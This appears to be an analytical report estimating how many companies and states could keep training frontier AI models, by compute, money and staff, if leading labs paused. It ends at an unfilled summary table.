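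Other chips are rented out. A cloud company can't rent a customer's chips to someone else until the contract ends, and customers are not giving them up. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. A company or state trying to assemble 100,000 chips would be bidding against companies that already earn money from them. If the leading labs stopped, though, the chips they rent might come onto the market and ease the shortage. The headroom figure leaves those chips out.

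Most of the chips in the total are recent, so age is a weaker objection than it sounds. Some chips from 2022 and 2023 are slow by today's standards, but the H100, a widely used 2023 chip, still comfortably meets the bar in sufficient numbers.

### Few sites are large enough

Scattering chips across sites matters more, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which is far easier within one site. Meeting the bar takes a single cluster of about 37,000 H100s for 90 days. An actor doesn't need all 100,000 chips in one place, because the experiments that take up most R&D compute can run elsewhere.

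In June 2026, Epoch AI published a table of large data centers that lists the owner and user of many of them. At the end of 2025, eleven of the listed sites had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, about 2.7 million in total, or a sixth of the world's operating compute. All eleven belonged to a hyperscaler or to SpaceXAI, and the table links each of them to at least one of the five labs. Only five other sites in the table had more than 37,000 chips and no link to those labs. Microsoft, Alibaba, CoreWeave and Oracle had one each, and the fifth, in Virginia, had no named user.

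By early June 2026, three sites without a link to the five labs had passed 100,000. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei and CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas, each had about 130,000, and DayOne's in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had about 280,000. Epoch AI lists no user for the Denton or Nusajaya sites.

This is a small number of candidates next to a headroom of 10 million, but the table is far from complete. Its sites held only about a quarter of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September the database covered an estimated 44% of global compute across 86 sites. In July, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gave 12 million H100-equivalents and 27% of the world's deployed compute for more than 60 sites. That implies a world total of 44 million, more than double all the chips sold by the previous December, so the 12 million probably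 includes sites still under construction.

More than half of the world's compute is therefore at sites nobody has publicly mapped. Very large sites are hard to hide from satellites, and Epoch AI has presumably found most of the American ones. Unmapped sites with 40,000 to 100,000 chips seem much more likely than very large ones, and they would be big enough for a training run that meets the bar.

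The neoclouds give some idea of what the unmapped part looks like. CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of chips, those 15 average fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each, probably spread over several sites. The true average may be higher, since CoreWeave benefits from looking large, but a neocloud with twice as many chips would still barely reach the bar, and only if no customers were using them.

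The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus 1 opened in Memphis. Power at the largest site doubles more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. In late May 2026, the largest site was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a million in July, and it projects two million for a Google site in late 2027. Almost all capacity at this scale is going to companies that already train frontier models.

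### How fast the total grows, and who gets the growth

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in its accounts. A November estimate by Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is similar, with compute capacity up 2.6-fold over a year.

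The leading labs have been growing faster than that. OpenAI went from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, and Anthropic from about 209,000 to 1.19 million. Their combined share of all the chips sold by each date rose from about 9% to 15%. The data for the other three labs are too incomplete to show a trend.

Most of the evidence for 2026 is about spending. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Both rates are above the growth in new chips, which suggests the two labs' share is still rising. Spending may exaggerate the rise because rental prices went up and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's chips, possibly well above the usual rate.

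In May, Epoch AI calculated that if two labs that together had 20% of the world's compute grew a third faster than the world as a whole (for example, fourfold a year against threefold), they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. It doubted that they could keep up that pace for so long, because they would run out of other people's chips to take over and would then depend on how fast factories can make new ones.

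The amount of compute outside the five labs is probably growing for now, even as the labs' share rises. Chip makers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they would sell about 5, 6, 8 and 10 million in the four quarters of 2026. With a quarter's delay for installation, about 39 million would be running by the end of December. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute over the year, roughly as Epoch AI expected, and the other three labs triple theirs, the five would use about 21 million, which is more than half of the total, up from 38%. That would leave about 18 million outside the five labs, nearly twice as many as a year before.

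## Counting the money and the people

A company or state that needs 100,000 chips can rent them, and the rent gives a rough price for staying at the frontier. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year takes 876 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. The upper half of that range is more likely for now, because rental prices climbed in early 2026.

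Staff, data and offices add to the cost of compute. Compute made up 57 to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, according to Awesome Capital (2026), an investment blog that repeats Epoch AI's figures. Dividing the rent by those shares gives roughly $2 billion to $4.5 billion a year for an actor that just meets the bar. The estimate is loose because Epoch AI took Anthropic's numbers from press reports of the company's own projections, and the compute share includes chips that serve users.

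### What the leaders spend

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). OpenAI spent about $30 million in 2017. A source told Reuters that the company was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion through 2030 (*OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). If that target counts from 2026, spending would average almost $140 billion a year over the following four years.

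Anthropic spent about $12 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the latest rate at close to $40 billion a year. Forlini reports from the prospectus that compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first. A drop would be odd at a company growing this fast, so the half-year and quarterly figures probably define compute differently.

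About half of OpenAI's compute and four fifths of Anthropic's compute spending have gone to R&D. If those shares still hold, each company spends roughly $25 billion to $30 billion a year on R&D compute, at least ten times the cost of meeting the bar.

### Where the money comes from

The largest technology companies can pay for AI with income from older businesses such as advertising, software and online retail. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on buildings and equipment, would reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) found six companies already spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Klein's six include SpaceX, which may explain part of the gap between that rate and Epoch's projection for 2026.

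Not all of this money buys AI chips, but the sums are far larger than the cost of training at the bar. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported operating income of more than $155 billion for the year. In the last quarter alone, it spent $41 billion on capex and still had $19.6 billion in free cash flow, enough to pay for at least four years of training at the bar.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they rely on investors, lenders and, increasingly, their own customers. SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between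 January and August.

Lenders have been willing to go a long way on expected revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $15 billion of the debt pays for five sites. Another $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips, in a deal that works as follows:

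1. A company created for the purpose borrows the money in stages and buys the chips as they arrive.
2. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its rent repays the lenders.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for Anthropic, but Anthropic depends on Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU system that goes into service, and on Google, which backs the rent on the buildings. A new actor would need a supplier with a similar financial stake in its success, or would have to borrow on the same terms as the unprotected $4.5 billion.

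So far, states have mostly put money into AI companies as ordinary investors. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A government could also pay for a training program directly from its budget.

### How many could pay for several years

An actor that can afford one year of frontier training may not be able to continue, because it has to pay again the next year, when the frontier may require a larger run. If enough developers stop that the largest run stays the same size, the cost stays at $2 billion to $4.5 billion a year. If the remaining developers keep scaling fourfold a year, the cost is 16 times as high in the third year. Cheaper chips would reduce that somewhat, to about what OpenAI spends today.

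| Situation | Cost in the first year | Cost in the third year | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bar stays at 10^26 FLOP | $2 billion to $4.5 billion | the same | More than 100 companies, many governments |
| The bar rises fourfold a year | $2 billion to $4.5 billion | $32 billion to $72 billion | About ten companies, a few governments |
| Matching OpenAI's planned spending | $50 billion | over $100 billion | Five to ten companies, a few governments |

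These counts are rough estimates. The first is based on the number of companies that could pay the bill with less than half of their yearly profits. Many of them are American or Chinese, so if all American and Chinese companies stopped, several dozen would remain, mostly banks, oil companies and manufacturers.

The ten companies in the second row would be Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft; Apple, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco, which each make roughly $100 billion in annual profit; and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, for as long as investors and customers support them. The list leaves out Oracle, although it is a hyperscaler, because its expansion depends heavily on OpenAI. Leading Chinese AI firms would also struggle to pay for frontier training from their own income. Epoch AI estimates that the top six earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although some have wealthy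 parent companies.

### How far the building boom depends on two customers

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing. In mid-November, OpenAI accounted for $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in contracts and most of a similar sum at Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion from the two labs. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including optional maximums, so actual spending could be much lower. The total also covers many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

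Company accounts give a firmer figure for Microsoft. Its backlog, the work customers have signed for but Microsoft hasn't yet delivered, was $368 billion in June 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. A year later it was $678 billion, and Microsoft said the backlog from customers other than OpenAI had grown by 25%. Those customers made up at most $368 billion of the 2025 backlog, so they made up at most 1.25 × $368 billion = $460 billion in June 2026. That leaves at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI.

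OpenAI accounts for a much smaller share of Microsoft's current revenue. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies. Between July and September, OpenAI paid $10 billion of Microsoft's $92.3 billion total revenue, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). OpenAI's share is rising, but Microsoft could lose it as a customer and still be very profitable.

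Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026). At their current rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $22 billion a quarter on compute, equal to 13% of that total. The labs matter most for data centers that companies have yet to build.

### Whether money would still flow after a halt

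A lab that stops frontier training still has customers to serve, and it may still have to pay for its chips. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and about $45 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the clouds deliver it. AIStockWire adds that Anthropic can end the contracts if a supplier seriously breaks the terms, and can drop some late deliveries from Microsoft, but neither provision covers a decision to stop training.

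If Anthropic paused alone and its rivals released better models, it could lose customers quickly and then struggle to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice, and that in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future business. That is about 15% of the $70.7 billion due in a year.

The build-out could then stall, and cloud companies with few other customers would suffer first. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the largest of these commitments, at the young cloud company Nscale, is 3,133 times Nscale's yearly revenue. Investors are already nervous. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. The difference came from how the two labs count sales through cloud partners, yet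 CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%. Cape Fear Advisors claims only that the falls followed the report. A halt would be far worse news for investors than a difference in how revenue is counted.

Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees limited near-term contract risk for the large clouds and more for specialised firms that depend on expensive financing, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He was considering an easing of the chip shortage, not a halt in training, but both would put the same companies at risk.

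Other users might instead take the freed chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up the compute they use for R&D, they would free half of OpenAI's fleet and four fifths of Anthropic's. As of December 2025, that was about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 18 actors at the bar. But it was only about 11% of the world's operating compute, and at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year the industry adds that much in about six weeks.

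Demand is also well ahead of supply. Epoch AI estimated in June that the use of AI models was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve it three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise found that even record spending was not meeting demand. Much of the freed capacity would probably go to running existing models, including the halted labs' own, so rents might barely fall. However, the demand forecasts depend on models continuing to improve. If improvement stopped, fewer new uses would appear and demand might grow much less than tenfold a year.

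The outcome depends on which companies halt. If one lab halted, or if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did, the remaining American companies would still be releasing better models and competing for chips, so a general stall seems unlikely. A halt by all American companies would remove the customers behind most of the growth in signed contracts, and new construction could slow sharply. Chips already in data centers would become cheaper to rent as indebted owners looked for tenants. That would help a company or state that needs only 100,000 chips, especially one that pays from its own profits or a public budget. A startup that relies on lenders might find them unwilling to fund more AI after losing money on it.

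### How many people it takes

Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. That figure includes sales, legal and support staff, so the technical staff must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

Small teams have come close to the leaders. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed around 200 contributors in its report on the V3 model of December 2024, and some of them labelled data or handled business matters. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 roughly matched the best closed general-purpose models of that year. Training used about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips. At Denain and Wu's utilisation rates, that is 1.5 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 30 to 65 times less than the bar. V3 shows that a few hundred people can design and train an excellent model, but not whether they could have kept 37,000 chips working together for 90 days.

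Running very large clusters reliably is probably the scarcest skill. The chips in a training run work in step, so one failure can stop all of them, and engineers must restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run at the bar would stop about every 80 minutes, and one with 370,000 chips about every eight minutes.

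Meta had written software that found faults and restarted the training run, and only three interruptions needed much work by hand. The cluster did useful work more than 90% of the time. A team without such tools, or without people who have built them before, would waste much of its rent on idle chips. It could hire some of this expertise from a cloud provider, which maintains the hardware for its tenants, but it could then continue only on the provider's terms.

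Experience also helps developers choose what to train. They test data mixtures and model designs on small models and predict which will work at full size, and a bad prediction can waste months of compute. Grok 4 had the largest known training run in total FLOP but was not markedly better than rivals trained with less compute, which suggests that extra chips are a poor substitute for good choices.

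### How the knowledge spreads

People take this experience with them when they change jobs. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner, and the company released its first Claude model two years later. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023 and published its first open-weight model within months. That model was far smaller than a frontier model, so Anthropic's two years are a better guide to how long a new company needs to train one, even with experienced founders and willing investors.

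Such moves also make lists of past models misleading. Inflection is among the 12 developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, but Microsoft had hired most of its staff in 2024. Microsoft isn't on the list, yet by July 2026 it had announced its first reasoning model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Thirty bonuses of that size would total $3 billion, as much as a year's spending at the bar. Most engineers cost far less, and a halt would probably make them easier to hire, because researchers who wanted to keep training large models would have to change employers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. A halt that covered companies but left their staff free to move would therefore pass some of the leaders'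 knowledge to the companies and states that kept training.

AI agents that write code should reduce the number of people an actor needs. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, though this is weak evidence of how many colleagues the agents replace. An actor that replaces staff with agents also needs more compute, since agents run on the same scarce chips as training.

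AI agents can write and test the software that keeps a cluster running, but someone still has to notice when a training run is failing for an unusual reason. A small team with good agents might be able to do work that once took several hundred people, although no outside team is known to have done so for a model that meets the bar.

The companies most likely to join a halt make the best AI agents. A pause in training wouldn't remove existing models from the market, so others could keep renting them unless the labs refused to serve competitors. Others could also fall back on open-weight models. Epoch AI found in June that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January.

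### Which requirement excludes more

At the current frontier, a lack of experienced people rules out more candidates than a lack of money. More than a hundred companies could pay $2 billion to $4.5 billion a year, but far fewer have a team that has trained a large model. The mid-2025 list has 12 developers, and adding those it misses, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft, brings the number to perhaps 20 or 30. An oil company or bank without such a team might be able to train a frontier model later, but it would probably need a year or two to buy one.

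If the bar keeps rising fourfold a year, money becomes a tighter limit than skilled people by about the third year, when only around ten companies could pay. Most of them already employ people who have trained large models. Teams like DeepSeek's would still have the skills but would need a wealthy parent company, a generous lender or a government to pay for the chips.

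## Which American companies would remain

If Anthropic stopped frontier training tomorrow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would continue at about the same scale, with Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft some way behind. All five can afford it. They differ mostly in who controls their chips and how strong their teams are, which would matter more if more companies stopped.

### If one leading lab stops

OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough that either could take over from the other. When Amazon (2026), a competitor of both, introduced its model Ergo on 1 December, it also tested other companies' models on software tasks that it had kept out of Ergo's training data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85% of them at the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 81%. On a set of much longer tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 73%, against 45% for GPT-6 Astra.

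Both labs have enough compute to meet the bar. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2026. OpenAI's fleet a year earlier had about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that ratio 5 gigawatts would be about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If half of those went to R&D, that would be more than 20 times the 100,000 an actor needs.

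But both rent nearly all of their compute, so they could keep training frontier AI only on their suppliers' terms. Several of those suppliers are also competitors. After SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic in May, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the company reserved the right to take the compute back if a customer's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

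Google could keep training frontier AI on its own. It owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, designs its own TPU chips and pays for its data centers largely out of advertising and cloud income, though it also rents capacity from SpaceX.

The effect on the other companies therefore depends on which of the three stops. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped, the others would lose a competitor but not a supplier. If Google DeepMind stopped, Google would have to decide whether to keep renting TPUs to Anthropic. As long as it did, OpenAI and Anthropic could both continue.

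### What happens to a stopped tenant's chips

A lab that stops training can keep its chips. Research takes about four fifths of Anthropic's compute spending, so the company would need about five times as many customer requests to fill all its chips with inference. If usage grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the whole industry in June, Anthropic would reach that level in about eight months. A paused lab would probably grow more slowly, because some customers would leave for newer models, and some of its chips would then be spare.

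The lease determines what the owner can do with spare chips. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is unusually short. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies describe it in their filings. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, some at Colossus 1 and some at Colossus 2. By October the companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, with full delivery expected in December. Either company can end the deal's two agreements on 90 days' notice, but can't give notice until January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other.

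If Anthropic stopped training now and wanted to end the lease, the first block of chips would come free in early April and the second at the end of May. SpaceX could end the lease on the same dates, which is a large risk for Anthropic. SpaceX's biggest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's whole compute bill for the quarter was nearly $10 billion, so about half of it seems to have gone to SpaceX, which will soon be able to end the lease on three months' notice.

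SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. It had a reason to sound confident, since it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic and that it need not publish the contracts. But market conditions support its claim. Rents were rising, and later that month Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

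The handover is fast. Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal on 6 May and expected more than 220,000 chips within the month, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Payments reached the full rate after June. If the next tenant took one or two months to move in, it could be using all of Anthropic's SpaceX chips six to eight months after Anthropic stopped, and some of them from about May.

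It is less clear whether SpaceX itself could train on Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays in the links between the site and its other data centers, and with mismatched chips. Tom's Hardware, in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, goes further and says the mixture made the site unusable for training Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Mixing chips is a real problem because a cluster with fast and slow chips tends to run at the pace of the slow ones.

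Calling Colossus 1 "unusable" is too strong, because it looks adequate for a run of 10^26 FLOP, though poor for one of 10^27. xAI trained Grok 3 there, and that was the largest known run when it came out in February 2025, half a year after the site opened. xAI later added newer chips, but about 150,000 of the site's chips were still H100s in mid-2025, and a run at the 10^26 bar needs only 37,000 H100s for 90 days.

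Under the big cloud contracts, by contrast, a lab that pauses still owes the money, and a cloud company that took the chips back early would be breaking the contract. It would have to wait for the contract to end or make a deal with the lab, and a paused lab with a huge bill and idle chips might welcome one.

With such a deal, Oracle would need another tenant because it has no frontier model team. Meta is an obvious one because it already rents from Oracle, as well as from Google and CoreWeave. Amazon would have more trouble re-letting its Indiana campus, which runs on its own Trainium2 chips, because many developers have written their software for Nvidia's. Amazon could use the site itself. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company did part of Ergo's post-training on Trainium.

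### If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stop

Meta and SpaceXAI would then be the largest developers left in the United States, and both have their own chips.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and rents more computing power. Its models have been its weakness. After Llama 4 disappointed developers in the spring of 2025, Meta set up a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired researchers from its competitors with very large pay packages. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after it was formed. In Amazon's tests, an open-weight version called Muse Spark Open solved 28% of the software tasks, compared with 81 to 85% for the two leaders' models. Meta's closed models are probably better than the open one, so the gap may overstate how far behind the company is. Meta could keep training frontier models on its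 own because it has the chips, the money and a team that has already developed and released a model.

SpaceXAI also has plenty of chips, but it has been renting them to other companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported in late November that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue this way. Musk had warned that renting out the chips might pay better than using them to build new AI.

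SpaceXAI would have about 400,000 chips left for its own training, before counting what Google and Reflection AI rent, if it reaches Musk's target for Colossus 2. He wanted more than a million chips running there by the end of the year, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Colossus 1 would bring the total to about 1.2 million. At June's price, each chip cost Anthropic about $3,850 a month, so $3.1 billion a month would rent roughly 800,000 of them.

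This estimate is rough because Musk may miss the target, the new chips may cost more each than the old ones (in which case Anthropic has fewer), and the size of Google's lease is unknown. But even a quarter of that remainder would be 100,000 modern chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s, which would be enough for SpaceXAI to meet the threshold. Musk has said that the company moved its own training to Colossus 2 before it let Colossus 1 go. Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 in May.

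SpaceXAI is therefore graded "able alone," which doesn't depend on whether it would want to continue. A halt by three labs might push it back toward training, because two of them are its main tenants and the competition it has struggled against would have stopped.

### If Meta and SpaceXAI stop as well

That leaves Microsoft and Amazon, which own two of the world's four largest computing fleets and have spent most of the AI boom renting them out. Both have recently become more serious about building models.

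Microsoft became able to train large models of its own sooner than its reputation suggests. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of the startup Inflection. It released its first large in-house model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The model was trained on about 15,000 H100s and entered a public ranking of chatbots in 13th place, Dataconomy (2025) reported. Microsoft trained the next, MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, according to Lockwood's *MAI-1*. MAI-Base-1 has 35 billion active weights, the ones it uses for any given token. A common rule of thumb allows six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight per token, which puts its pre-training at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

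Then, in August and September 2026, Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200s in 38 days, as Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, reported. In 16-bit arithmetic, a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 30% utilisation, the run comes to

16,000 × (0.3 × 2.5 × 10^15) × (38 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP,

or twice that if Microsoft trained in 8-bit. Either way, it is between six and thirteen times the size of the previous run and somewhat below the bar of 10^26. The same chips running for 90 days would reach the bar or pass it. Microsoft was also still post-training the model in October, and this might take the finished model over the line.

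Microsoft's claims about its model's quality have softened. In October, Suleyman reportedly told staff that MAI-Base-2 beat the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the compute. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers report log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Microsoft then reported 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, and Suleyman said the model was "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6's base model, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). On OpenAI's scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and the newest models score below 0.8.

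That is a strong result for a company with so little experience training large models, but it covers only pre-training, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. If the quarter was about right, the base model of GPT-5.6 would have taken 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, well below the 10^27 that outside estimates give for the year's largest runs.

Microsoft also released seven post-trained models on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that one of them, MAI Code 2, achieves 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Microsoft chose the comparison, and one coding model's results are weak evidence of how good the others are.

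Microsoft started slowly partly because of its contract with OpenAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes a revised agreement that lets Microsoft compete with OpenAI directly. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, said the long-term aim was self-sufficiency (Foley, *Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). From 2027 Microsoft plans to run its own products mainly on Maia, a chip it designs itself (InfoQ, *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions*, 2026). That may free more Nvidia chips for training.

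On this evidence, Microsoft could train a frontier model on its own, but only just. It is probably three to six months from finishing a model above the bar, and the training run would take most of that time.

Amazon is further back. In July it dropped most of its Nova models to focus on a single frontier model (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*), and it released Ergo in December. Anyone can download Ergo's weights, but unlike most open-weight developers, Amazon has an enormous computing fleet of its own. It forecasts $220 billion in capital spending for 2026.

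Ergo solved 65% of Amazon's software tasks, which is better than the previous generation of closed models (GPT-5.5 solved 55%) but clearly worse than the current one. It solved about 20% of the very long tasks, while the current closed models scored between 45% and 73%. GPT-5.5 was already on sale in May, so Ergo seems to lag by about half a year to a year, at least in coding. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone".

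Amazon hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Ergo. The model has 1.1 trillion total weights, about as many as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which is built on MAI-Base-1. If the two models also have similar numbers of active weights and were trained on similar amounts of data, Ergo's training run used closer to 10^25 FLOP than 10^26. This inference is weak because a model with the same total number of weights can use many more of them at a time.

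### How long it takes to build a team

Amazon's delay would depend on how quickly it could make the jump Microsoft has just made, and there are only a few cases from which to estimate that.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, started from nothing in 2023 and released Grok 3, whose training run was well above the bar, a little under two years later. That includes the time to build a data center. Meta took about ten months, but it already had the chips and several hundred people who had worked on Llama. Microsoft needed two and a half years from the Inflection hires to a run near the bar, with a partner's contract holding it back for some of that time.

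Amazon's grade is "able later", with an estimated delay of six to twelve months before its first run at the bar, which will probably be the model after Ergo. It resembles Meta in 2025 more than xAI in 2023, because it has the chips and its team has already trained a model of over a trillion weights. Amazon could be quicker if it already has a larger run under way, which outsiders might not know. It could also be slower, because it has been releasing its own large models since 2024 and still had to restart this summer.

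Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 and had no product. Thinking Machines Lab, another young laboratory, is led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. It raised $2 billion in 2025 and launched a service for adapting other developers' open-weight models. Two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

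Both labs have people who know how to train frontier models, because some of them have done it at OpenAI. But staying at the bar costs $2 billion to $4.5 billion a year, so sums like these would last only about a year. Both figures date from 2025, and a single funding round could change this for either company. Once it had the money, a lab would need to find chips to rent, which takes months in a tight market, and then train on them for perhaps half a year, as xAI did at Colossus 1, so about a year in total seems reasonable. Both labs are therefore able later, and because they would be renting, they would then be able only on others' terms. Safe Superintelligence has used Google's TPUs, for instance, so a halt in which Google also stopped renting out chips could set it back.

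A wider halt would otherwise help them, since it would free both researchers and chips.

Several other American companies, including Oracle, CoreWeave and Apple, have chips or money but no team that has trained a large general-purpose model in recent years. They could buy a team, but one to two years is an optimistic estimate for a company starting from scratch to train a frontier model, so the count excludes them. It also excludes Nvidia, Reflection AI and the other American open-weight developers apart from Amazon.

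### The count for the first three cases

| Who stops | Able alone | Able on others' terms | Able later | Able now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
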